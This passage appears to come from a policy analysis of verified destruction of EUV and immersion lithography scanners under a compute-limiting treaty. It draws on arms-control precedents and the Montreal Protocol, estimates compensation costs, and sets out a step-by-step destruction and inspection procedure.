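A much smaller incentive also helped. Don Parman, the new American project officer, learned that the air force was not releasing bombers and so had not received the gasoline promised for its trucks. He had the fuel delivered, and a month later the air force released several aircraft. Crews cut up the last heavy bomber in May 2001.

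In May 2002 the Pentagon hired a company to eliminate 31 SS-19 missiles that Ukraine had stored while looking for a buyer. Ukraine asked for a delay. In October 2003 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had bought 30 of them for about $50 million in cash or debt relief, and that the last had arrived in March. American officials had not known about the sale. An owner could sell a scanner due for destruction in the same way, so inspectors should seal the machines when the owner signs the destruction contract rather than when the crew arrives.

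### Two disposal plants that Russia never used

The program's most expensive failures were two plants in Russia for disposing of rocket fuel. The first was meant to turn 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel, into industrial solvent. The Pentagon hired the American company Thiokol in 1995 to build it at Krasnoyarsk. The equipment was ready for testing in January 2002, but by then Russia had too little heptyl left to justify running the plant.

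In *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs* (2003), Steensma, a senior auditor in the Pentagon inspector general's office, explained to Congress where the heptyl rocket fuel had gone. In 1992, Russian officials had told the Pentagon that space launches would use only about 3,000 tonnes. In 1993, the United States agreed to let Russia sell commercial launches, which made the fuel more valuable. Between 1995 and mid-2002, Russia launched 102 space rockets that used an estimated 12,500 tonnes, and it may have burned as much again in engine tests.

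The plant and its logistics cost $94.4 million. Steensma's office found several weaknesses in the agreements behind it:

- Russia had no obligation to deliver any heptyl, and the United States had no remedy if it didn't.
- American officials had no right to inspect the tanks where Russia stored the fuel.
- Audits required 30 days' notice, and the Pentagon could carry out at most three a year.
- The auditors compared serial numbers on fuel containers with a list, but lacked the equipment to check safely what was inside.
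- The Pentagon had carried out no audit of the transport and storage equipment since June 1999.

The second plant was meant to burn solid fuel. In 1997 Lockheed Martin won a $52.4 million contract to design and test equipment that would dispose of 17,494 tonnes of it. The project moved from Perm to Votkinsk because of environmental objections, but local people opposed it there too. In January 2003 Russia said it could not provide the land. By April 2003 the Pentagon had spent $99.7 million, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General.

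In a 2005 report, the GAO put the cost of the two failures at almost $200 million and found that the Pentagon had managed the program better since 2003. For solid fuel, the Pentagon changed the terms so that it would reimburse Russia only after Russia had burned the fuel, which meant Russia would bear the cost if it failed again.

The parties to a scanner treaty could use the same rule and pay an owner only after inspectors had certified that its machine was destroyed. They should also obtain a binding list of machines before building a special hall to destroy them. A $100 million hall would cost about $330,000 per machine if 300 scanners were destroyed there, but $3.3 million per machine if only 30 were.

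### Who paid under other treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes each state pay for destroying its own weapons and production plants, and for verification unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. Russia still received a great deal of foreign help, and donors who wanted the weapons gone soon had a reason to give it. American aid included building a chemical weapons destruction plant (Congressional Research Service, 2009). According to the title of a 2006 GAO report listed by the National Academies, the Pentagon needed more reliable data to estimate the cost and schedule of that plant, at Shchuch'ye.

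The CFE treaty gave Belarus a similar obligation, but in February 1995 it stopped destroying tanks and other weapons, citing economic difficulties. According to Wallner, Belarus said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than destroy them at high cost, and it expected money from the West. A diplomatic protest by the NATO countries had no effect. Belarus resumed work only in October, after the German foreign minister had assured it of support and the first technical aid had arrived. By then it could no longer meet the November deadline.

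Wallner estimates that Germany's own reductions cost more than 100 million marks and argues that such costs gave states a strong incentive to export weapons instead of destroying them. States with EUV fabs are much richer than Belarus was and could easily pay for the crews, so a rule that the owner pays is more realistic for scanners. But these states would have even more reason to sell, because a used scanner is worth far more than a used tank.

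The best precedent for compensation comes from the chemical industry. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Richer members finance its Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply. The factories that made these chemicals, unlike missiles, were civilian businesses.

ACHR News' *India to get $82 million to phase out cfc's* (2000) reports that India's grant would compensate CFC producers for keeping to annual production ceilings. Closing the last five CFC plants in China cut the country's output to about 550 tonnes a year, from a peak of 55,000 in 1998, according to an article on the Global Policy Forum's site. The remaining production was for asthma inhalers. The World Bank (2013), which managed the work, says China closed its CFC capacity nearly three years early.

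In a 2013 agreement, the fund offered China up to $385 million, and in return China must close and dismantle its production lines for HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced many CFCs (UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*). Plants that take the money may not switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, although the Protocol does not restrict that use. The first $95 million was paid out only as the World Bank confirmed annual cuts in production, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014).

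The fund also tracked equipment in factories that used CFCs. Chinese tobacco companies used CFC-11 to puff up tobacco leaves, and UNIDO's *Project Completion Report for Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out In China* lists which factories dismantled their equipment, including some that received no subsidy. A similar list for scanners should include machines whose owners decline compensation, because those machines could otherwise go uncounted.

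IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) notes that monitoring stations detected unexpected and persistent emissions of CFC-11 even after the closures, which suggested that someone was making the chemical again. Paying to close known plants does not stop anyone from opening new ones. A secret scanner would be harder to detect because it releases no telltale gas.

### An estimate for scanners

The first cost, for destroying the machines and having inspectors witness it, should be modest. An inspection force of 300 people working for three years at $300,000 per person a year would cost $270 million, or $0.9 million per machine for 300 scanners. Adding $1.1 million per scanner for crews, transport and a hall brings the total to $2 million each. That is a guess, but even five times as much would be small compared with the value of the machines.

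For that value, the average price of a new EUV scanner is a starting point. ASML's 2025 sales of EUV systems came to about €11.6 billion for 48 machines, or roughly €242 million each. ASML counts 314 EUV machines in use, so replacing them all would cost

314 × €242 million ≈ €76 billion

or about $87 billion at $1.15 to the euro. This is more than twice ASML's entire revenue in 2025, which heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) gives as €32.7 billion. The owners paid less than $87 billion in total, because many of the 314 are older and cheaper models. The 2025 average also includes a few of the very expensive High-NA machines.

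For immersion scanners, Brown and Khan's estimate that Chinese fabs spent more than $13 billion on 179 machines gives an average of about $73 million, though Tom's Hardware questions the machine numbers. At that price, all 343 immersion scanners in the Chinese count would cost

343 × $73 million ≈ $25 billion

to replace. This leaves out the rest of the world, for which there is no comparable count.

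An owner whose scanner is destroyed loses less than the price of a new one, because the scanner is already partly worn out or out of date. If a scanner lasts 15 years and the average one is five years old, two-thirds of its value remains. Both figures are assumptions, but book values would be a poor substitute because companies may write off a scanner long before they stop using it. Second-hand prices are a better guide for immersion scanners, but used EUV machines are hardly ever sold.

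The largest loss could be the chips that the scanners no longer print. A current EUV scanner running around the clock could do the EUV work for about 96,000 wafers a year, if each wafer needs 20 exposures. Suppose it manages half of that, each finished wafer sells for $15,000, and the owner saves half the price in costs by not making it. The loss is then

48,000 × $7,500 = $360 million

a year, which is more than the scanner cost. For 314 machines it would be about $113 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because older scanners are slower, and the calculation credits the scanner with the earnings of a whole production line.

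| Cost | 314 EUV scanners | 343 immersion scanners in China |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking and witnessing, at $2 million each | $0.6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Price of new machines | $87 billion | $25 billion |
| Remaining value, at two-thirds of the new price | $58 billion | $17 billion |
| Lost chip output per year | Up to about $113 billion | Not estimated |

The two fleets would cost $112 billion to replace, which is 32 times what Congress appropriated for Cooperative Threat Reduction from 1992 to 2000, or about 16 times after adjusting for inflation. Destroying all 657 machines would cost about $1.3 billion, well within what that program spent. A Cooperative Threat Reduction program for scanners could therefore afford the crews and inspectors for a worldwide treaty, but could not compensate the owners.

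Compensation becomes affordable if the treaty requires the destruction of only surplus machines. Destroying a tenth of the EUV scanners would eliminate about $6 billion in remaining value, which is close to the $3.5 billion of the 1990s after adjusting for inflation. A fund should pay at most the remaining value of these machines and nothing for lost output. If a cap on AI chips leaves a scanner with nothing it may print, the owner loses that output whether or not the scanner is destroyed.

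Somebody will probably have to compensate the owners of destroyed scanners, because companies own most scanners, whereas Ukraine's bombers belonged to the state. In many countries, a government that orders a company to destroy its property must compensate it. ASML would also lose income from servicing the scanners. According to heise online, it earned €2.5 billion from maintaining and upgrading customers' machines in the first quarter of 2026.

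### What payments encourage owners to do

A fixed payment for each retired scanner would encourage owners to buy machines just to retire them. If a fund paid $73 million per immersion scanner and a dealer sold old ones for $40 million, an owner could buy one, hand it over and make $33 million without giving up any scanner it uses. An owner might also keep a worn-out machine it would otherwise have scrapped, to collect the payment.

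The Multilateral Fund faced a similar problem, since its agreement with China also pays for idle production capacity. Paying for idle plants can be worthwhile because they can restart, but it also rewards companies for having built too much. According to UNEP, working groups of the fund's executive committee discussed a cut-off date and penalty clauses in 2009. Under a cut-off date, owners would receive no payment for capacity they added afterwards. For scanners, the date would have to come before any public talk of compensation.

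Paying for a verified fall in total capacity, as the World Bank did with HCFC production, would remove the profit from buying scanners to destroy them. A state that bought a scanner and then destroyed it would earn nothing, because its total capacity would not have changed.

China's plan for tobacco factories included a bidding system. In an auction for scanners, owners would name a price for retiring a machine, and the fund would accept the lowest offers. This could work for immersion scanners, which many companies own. Only a handful of companies own EUV scanners, so they could easily agree to keep their bids high.

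Salvage creates a different problem with scanners, because the parts the owner has most reason to keep are the ones the crew most needs to break. In Ukraine, workers sold the scrap from missile sites, and the proceeds from some old fuel tanks went to the defense ministry. These sales were harmless because the scrap steel could not be used to launch a missile.

A fund can counter this by refusing to pay anything for a machine until inspectors have confirmed that every listed module is broken. If the fund pays P for the machine, the hidden part is worth V to the owner and inspectors detect its absence with probability p, cheating pays only if

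V > p × P

To deter an owner from keeping a lens worth $20 million when the payment is $50 million, inspectors would need at least a 40 percent chance of catching them. If the fund also withheld payment for the owner's other machines, as the United States reportedly threatened to do over Ukraine's bombers, a 4 percent chance would be enough with ten machines at stake.

This method is weak because V is not always a market price. A company may want to sell a spare lens for $20 million, but a government that plans to leave the treaty may value it at far more than any fund would pay. Payments can make honest retirement attractive to companies and to governments that are short of money. If a government wants the scanner itself, the treaty would have to rely on inspectors to find the missing part.

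## A worked destruction procedure for an EUV and an immersion DUV scanner

No treaty contains a procedure for destroying a scanner, so the one below combines steps from arms-control treaties with military and industrial practice. Nobody has tried it on a real machine. In this example, a state has 20 standard EUV scanners and three spare sets of projection optics. A treaty requires it to retire five scanners and lets it keep the other 15, and ASML and ZEISS have agreed to share their records with the treaty body.

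The crew must break six listed modules in each retired scanner: the projection optics, illuminator, stages, metrology frame, source vessel and drive laser. The owner may keep ordinary equipment such as pumps, and may keep collectors and droplet generators under a delivery quota.

### From notice to certificate

1. The state declares every scanner and listed module, including spares, with serial numbers and locations. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for dedicated spares, which guards against hidden duplicates like Iran's reactor tubes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) imagines a treaty under which states would report unique identifiers for AI chips and for the machines that make them. The declaration should cover training machines too, because the INF protocol, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, required the elimination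 of training missiles and launchers.
2. The treaty body approves one destruction plan for each scanner model, and the owner then gives 30 days' notice of each retirement, as under INF. The six-month wait for chemical plants would be too long here. After the notice, the owner may not replace any listed module.
3. Inspectors test the scanner while it still runs. They have it print a pattern on a marked wafer and compare the modules' serial numbers with ASML's service records. The precedent is the CFE rule that a tank must arrive as a complete assembly, and the test guards against a machine put together from rejected parts.
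4. The owner shuts the scanner down, and inspectors seal the listed modules the same day. They then stay day and night, as OPCW inspectors did at plants destroying munitions, so that nobody can swap a module after the test.
5. The crew removes gases, tin and electrical hazards, following the practice of working fabs. This prevents accidents that could injure people and force the inspectors to leave.
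6. The owner takes out the parts it may keep. CFE let owners keep everything the treaty did not name, but here only named parts may leave, so that nobody can carry off a valuable sensor inside an unlisted assembly.
7. Inspectors escort the modules to a separate hall, where the crew opens the optics and inspectors mark and photograph each mirror. The American field test of 1967 is the precedent for a separate hall, which keeps inspectors from learning the fab's secrets. The marks guard against substitution.
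8. The crew breaks the mirrors first and the other modules afterwards. At Al Hakam, workers likewise wrecked the equipment before burying it in concrete. If the work stops halfway, the hardest part to replace is already gone.
9. Inspectors keep the debris under seal until both governments have accepted their report. Under INF, the destroyed foundations of missile shelters had to stay visible to satellites for six months or until an inspection. Without the debris, nobody could settle a later dispute.
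10. The leaders of both teams sign a record, and the treaty body issues a certificate once it has resolved any objections. The CFE protocol, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, did not treat the destruction of a target aircraft as complete while any ambiguity remained. The scanner counts toward the limit until the certificate exists, so an owner can't profit from an unfinished job.

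Step 6 depends on a short list of permitted items. Inspectors could check a few dozen items at the door of a fab, but not a list as long as the one the Pentagon used when it stopped selling F-14 parts. The Pentagon's retired F-14s contained about 76,000 components, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Military limits inventory for surplus auctions* (2007). The ban covered 163,000 types of component, including parts from other aircraft.

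### Tin and hydrogen

EUV scanners use a lot of hydrogen, according to the vacuum pump maker Edwards, and a cutting torch could ignite any that remains in the source vessel. The crew therefore has to shut off the hydrogen supply and flush the vessel with nitrogen before cutting. NY Creates' *Policy for Equipment Decontamination* (2024), which applies to a chip research complex in Albany, New York, requires workers to purge gas lines repeatedly, disconnect them and cap both ends.

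The hydrogen flow does not fully prevent tin from building up on the walls of the source vessel, according to Holland High Tech's *Plasma assisted removal of tin under EUV source conditions*. Solid tin is fairly harmless, but hydrogen can turn it into stannane, a toxic and flammable gas, and cutting the vessel with a torch would produce metal fumes. The crew should let the droplet generator cool, scrape out loose tin and cut the vessel with a saw or shears.

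Decontamination also gives an owner a chance to smuggle parts out. NY Creates requires workers to seal contaminated parts and waste in labeled containers, and an encoder would easily fit inside one. Inspectors should watch workers fill the containers or X-ray the sealed containers afterwards. Workers must also remove chemical labels and warning signs before a machine leaves the site, so they would need instructions to leave the inspectors' tags in place.

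Some of the paperwork would be useful for a treaty. NY Creates' *Equipment Decommissioning and Removal Procedure* (2025) requires workers to post a copy of the signed checklist on the equipment and leave it there until the equipment reaches its final destination. A treaty could add module serial numbers to this checklist. But NY Creates has to keep its decontamination certificates for only one year, and a treaty body would need them for as long as the treaty lasts.

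### Why a ruined coating is not enough

The simplest way to disable an EUV mirror is to ruin its reflective coating, but several laboratories have shown that they can replace the coating. *Recovery of EUVL substrates* describes how researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory etched the molybdenum and silicon layers off highly polished glass. The shape and roughness of the glass hardly changed, and after recoating it reflected as much EUV light as before.

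The method also works on full-size collectors. In *Lifetime and refurbishment of multilayer LPP collector mirrors* (2013), Feigl, Perske and colleagues tested two kinds of repair at the German company optiX fab. When they kept the old coating and renewed only its surface, the mirror regained about 90 percent of its original reflectivity. A collector they stripped and recoated reflected an average of 43.8 percent of the light, up from 39.8 percent with its first coating. They call such repairs cost-effective.

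Damaging only a mirror's coating would not reliably destroy the mirror, because someone might strip the coating and reuse the glass. Rigaku's *Refurbishing Used Optics* advertises coating removal as a commercial service, including for EUV mirrors. *Reflectivity and surface roughness of multilayer-coated substrate recovery layers* describes a plastic film that researchers put under the coating so that they could later remove both without damaging the glass. Smearing a mirror with tin would be no more reliable. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) describes a way to clean tin drops off small mirror samples without taking them out of the vacuum chamber.

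None of these tests used a complete set of projection mirrors, which must be shaped far more exactly than a collector but need to be only slightly smoother. Collector makers polish to a roughness below 0.2 nanometers, according to Laser Focus World's *Multilayer mirrors enable next-generation EUV lithography*, while ZEISS's limit for the finest roughness of projection mirrors is 0.1 nanometers. A treaty should assume that ZEISS, at least, could recoat a projection mirror.

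Grinding the surface does more damage. Grinding off one millimeter of glass removes 20 million times the 50-picometer tolerance for the mirror's overall shape. But this leaves a block of suitable glass in roughly the right shape, which a company with the right instruments could polish again, so the crew also has to break the mirror.

### How much damage is enough

The U.S. Department of Defense's rules for scrapping military equipment, *DoD Manual 4160.28, Volume 2* (2022), offer two useful ideas. They let crews destroy only the "key points" of some items, but if nobody can identify those points, crews must reduce the whole item to scrap. For other items, the manual provides for a limit on the size of the remains, such as one millimeter.

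The Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022) requires crews to completely destroy lenses and other optical components, but gives no size for the pieces. Its rule for ceramic armor is more useful, because crews must reduce the material to unrecognizable rubble or particles. The table applies that standard to mirrors. The sizes in it are proposals that engineers would have to test on real modules.

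| Module | Sufficient damage | How a witness can check |
|---|---|---|
| Projection optics | Grind the reflective face of all six mirrors, then crush each mirror into pieces under 2 centimeters | Match each mirror to its photograph, see the face turn dull, then sieve the rubble |
| Illuminator | Crush every mirror and facet array into pieces under 1 millimeter | Photograph each array with all its facets in place, watch it enter the crusher, then sieve the rubble |
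| Wafer and mask stages | Break the mirror blocks, cut the frames away from assembly joints, crush motors, sensors and encoders one by one | Compare the parts with ASML's list as they enter the crusher |
| Metrology frame | Cut it in at least two places away from assembly joints, and crush its sensors | Measure the gaps and look for bolt holes near the cuts |
| Source vessel | Cut through the wall and through the mounts for the collector and the droplet generator | See that each mount is in two pieces |
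| Drive laser | Cut every amplifier in two and crush the small laser that starts the pulse | Count the amplifiers against TRUMPF's records |

A sieve makes the result easy to check, and anything that does not fall through goes back into the crusher. The illuminator needs a finer sieve because some of its facets might fall through a 2-centimeter mesh whole. If the treaty also aims to prevent copying, the projection mirrors should pass through the finer sieve too. Even grains may preserve some of the coating's layers, so the treaty body should keep all the rubble.

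Cuts through metal should be wide. For many weapon parts, the Defense Logistics Agency requires cutting with a torch that removes at least half an inch of metal along the cut, so that the two sides no longer fit together. The heat also warps them. The Department of Defense allows precision cutting only to make items easier to move or handle, and a scanner procedure likewise should not count a clean saw cut through a frame as destruction.

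If ASML refuses to list a stage's motors and sensors, the manual's rule about key points suggests crushing the whole stage. This would also expose fewer of ASML's secrets.

### Debris and signatures

The CFE Treaty let states dispose of the debris as they wished. Metal from scanners can go to a smelter once both governments have accepted the inspectors' report. The mirrors are harder to recycle because their low-expansion glass softens at a much higher temperature than bottle glass. The rubble from one set of mirrors would probably fit in a few drums, so the treaty body could store it.

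The American manual requires two signatures for each destroyed item, one from a person who did or witnessed the work and one from a government employee, usually one level higher, who verified it. If witnessing is impossible, the verifier may inspect only the remains, provided the chain of custody is unbroken. Signing a false certificate is a felony.

These rules work only if staff follow them. The GAO traced the mistaken sales of F-14 parts to breakdowns in the Pentagon's controls. Both signatures on an American certificate come from the same side, whereas the INF Treaty required one from each side. A scanner certificate should follow the INF Treaty and list every mirror by its mark, with photographs from before and after destruction, because a certificate for "one scanner" would not show which optics the crew broke.

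### What changes for an immersion DUV scanner

The ten steps are the same for an immersion scanner, but it has no hydrogen supply, tin source or vacuum vessel. Its listed modules are the projection lens, the illuminator, and the stages with their encoders and grating plates. The excimer laser, which is easy to replace, can go to another permitted scanner.

For the test in step 3, the owner prints lines with a half-pitch of about 40 nanometers. A dry scanner cannot print finer than about 52 nanometers in one exposure, so the pattern shows that the machine contains a working immersion lens. Printing a second layer on top of the first tests the stages.

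The lens needs a different destruction method because its elements sit inside a metal barrel. The crew can open the barrel, compare the elements with ZEISS's list and crush each one. Or they can crush the closed barrel in a press, which would better protect ZEISS's design, but inspectors would have to search the debris for surviving elements. Inspectors should sieve the debris in either case. The crew also has to break the grating plates one by one.

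The laser gas contains fluorine, which is toxic and corrosive. Before anyone disconnects the laser, technicians have to pump the gas out through a filter that captures the fluorine, then flush the chamber. NY Creates requires cleaned surfaces to have a pH between 5 and 9 and no detectable fluoride. That test applies to the laser and its pipes, not to the lens rubble, because the lenses themselves may contain calcium fluoride. NY Creates also requires parts intended for reuse to meet a decontamination guideline from SEMI (2015), the chip equipment industry's association.

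Immersion DUV scanners will have less complete service records than EUV scanners because of second-hand sales and outside repairs, so inspectors will have to rely more on test prints and their own marks. Inspectors should also have the crew finish destroying one scanner before opening the next, because a hall full of identical lenses would make substitution easy.

### The parts ledger

In the EUV example, the state begins with 20 sets of projection optics in scanners and three in storage. Each set has six mirrors.

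| | Sets in scanners | Spare sets | Total sets | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the retirements | 20 | 3 | 23 | 138 |
| After five retirements | 15 | 3 | 18 | 108 |

At any later inspection, the total should equal

opening total + deliveries − certified destructions − certified exports

With no deliveries or exports, the state must show 23 − 5 = 18 sets. If it can show only 17, one is missing and may be in a hidden scanner. If inspectors find 19, the original declaration was false or a supplier made an unreported delivery. Inspectors should count mirrors as well as sets, because an owner could secretly take single mirrors from several sets and combine them. Each of the other listed modules needs its own ledger.

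Even if the total is correct, the state now has more spares per scanner. It had three spare sets for 20 scanners, or 15 percent, and now has three for 15, or 20 percent. Those three sets could support three extra scanners if the owner obtained the other modules. A treaty could cap spares at 15 percent, which would allow two sets for 15 scanners and require the state to destroy one of the three.

### Swapping worn optics into a condemned scanner

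The ledger would still balance if the state broke its worst optics and kept its best. Suppose the three spare sets are worn, and each of their mirrors reflects 65 percent of the light instead of 68. A worn set then passes

(0.65 / 0.68)⁶ ≈ 0.76

or 76 percent as much light as a good one. Before the inspectors arrive, technicians put the worn sets into three of the scanners due for destruction and move the good sets into storage. The crew destroys five sets and the ledger shows 18, as it should. But the state now has 18 good sets instead of 15 good and three worn ones. In terms of light, it has gained 3 × 0.24 ≈ 0.7 of a set.

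The state would gain more by swapping in optics that no longer work at all. A dead set is useless to the owner but still counts as one entry in the ledger. If the crew destroyed three dead sets in place of good ones, the state would keep three more working sets than it should. The simplest remedy is to list dead sets separately in the ledger and give no credit for destroying them. The test print would also reveal a dead set installed in a scanner.

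A worn set might pass the test print, so inspectors should also measure how much light reaches the wafer and compare it with the scanner's past performance. A sudden drop shortly before retirement would suggest a swap. Worn collectors also reduce the light, so inspectors need to measure the light after the collector as well as at the wafer.

Service records make a swap harder to hide. The treaty could require each scanner to contain the same projection optics that it had, according to ASML's records, on a date before the negotiations began. If the owner has changed them since, it would have to produce the old set. Technicians seem to replace projection optics rarely, so any change would stand out. The rule should not exempt routine repairs, because an owner could describe a swap of worn optics as a like-for-like replacement. NY Creates exempts such replacements from its decommissioning procedure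 unless they involve hazardous materials.

If the records are incomplete, comparing the mirrors with ZEISS's surface maps could serve as a backup, though an untested one.

The treaty could also let inspectors draw by lot which scanners to retire, then seal those machines within hours. If an owner had put worn optics into three of its 20 scanners beforehand, the chance that a draw of five would include all three is

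C(17, 2) / C(20, 5) = 136 / 15,504 ≈ 0.9%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines from n. Any worn sets the draw missed would stay in scanners the owner needs. Owners would object because they would rather retire their oldest machines, so the draw might have to take place separately within each model.

These checks leave three gaps. An owner can run a scanner hard, neglect its maintenance and then retire it with its original, worn optics. This is hard to forbid, but it gains the owner little. The records may also be false, and a government that distrusts ASML or the Netherlands might not accept them. The most serious gap is a set of optics missing from both the records and the ledger, perhaps from one of the 26 EUV scanners that ASML counts as decommissioned.

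Witnesses might reveal such a set. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI, including claims about chip production. Moving and realigning 2 tonnes of optics takes a skilled crew, so several people would know about a swap, though fewer would need to know about a crate that stays unopened.

### Strict, middle and lenient versions

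The procedure above is the middle of three versions. A strict version would destroy the whole scanner and check every mirror against ZEISS's map. A lenient version would break only the projection optics. Inspectors would attend the test print and sealing, then return for the breaking.

The inspection costs in the table assume $1,500 per inspector per day, which is $300,000 a year spread over 200 days in the field. The team sizes and durations are guesses.

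| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew breaks | Everything, with mirrors reduced to grains under 1 millimeter | The six listed modules | The projection optics |
| What the owner keeps | Nothing | Collectors, droplet generators and ordinary equipment | Everything except the optics |
| Inspectors | 10 for 60 days | 10 for 30 days | 4 for 4 days |
| Inspection cost per scanner | $900,000 | $450,000 | $24,000 |
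| Secrets at risk | Surface maps of every mirror, and the inside of every module | The inside of the listed modules, and a few surface maps | The inside of the optics housing |
| Main gaps | Undeclared spares | Undeclared spares, and small parts hidden in equipment the owner keeps | Undeclared spares, swaps while inspectors are away, and reuse of stages and sources |

The lenient version saves money mainly by letting owners salvage modules. If those modules were worth only a tenth of the price of a new EUV scanner, which averages €242 million, they would be worth about $28 million, or 60 times the inspection cost of the middle version. Owners would therefore push for the lenient version even if someone else paid the inspectors.

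People may also want to restore a mostly intact machine decades later. In April 2026, twenty years after the US Navy retired the F-14, a Senate committee approved a bill to give three surplus F-14s to a museum commission and let it restore one to flying condition (Janes, 2026). A scanner without optics is harder to restore than a complete aircraft, but one hidden set of optics could be enough to make it work again.

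The strict version suits a state that must give up all its EUV scanners, because such a state has no permitted use for the parts and a single hidden machine would break the treaty's central promise. The middle version suits a state that keeps some scanners, because it removes the parts most useful for restoring others without wasting pumps and collectors. The lenient version best suits an immersion scanner that the owner is converting to a dry one, since the converted machine needs its stages and laser. Inspectors should still be present the whole time the immersion lens is being removed and destroyed, which would add only a few days to their visit.
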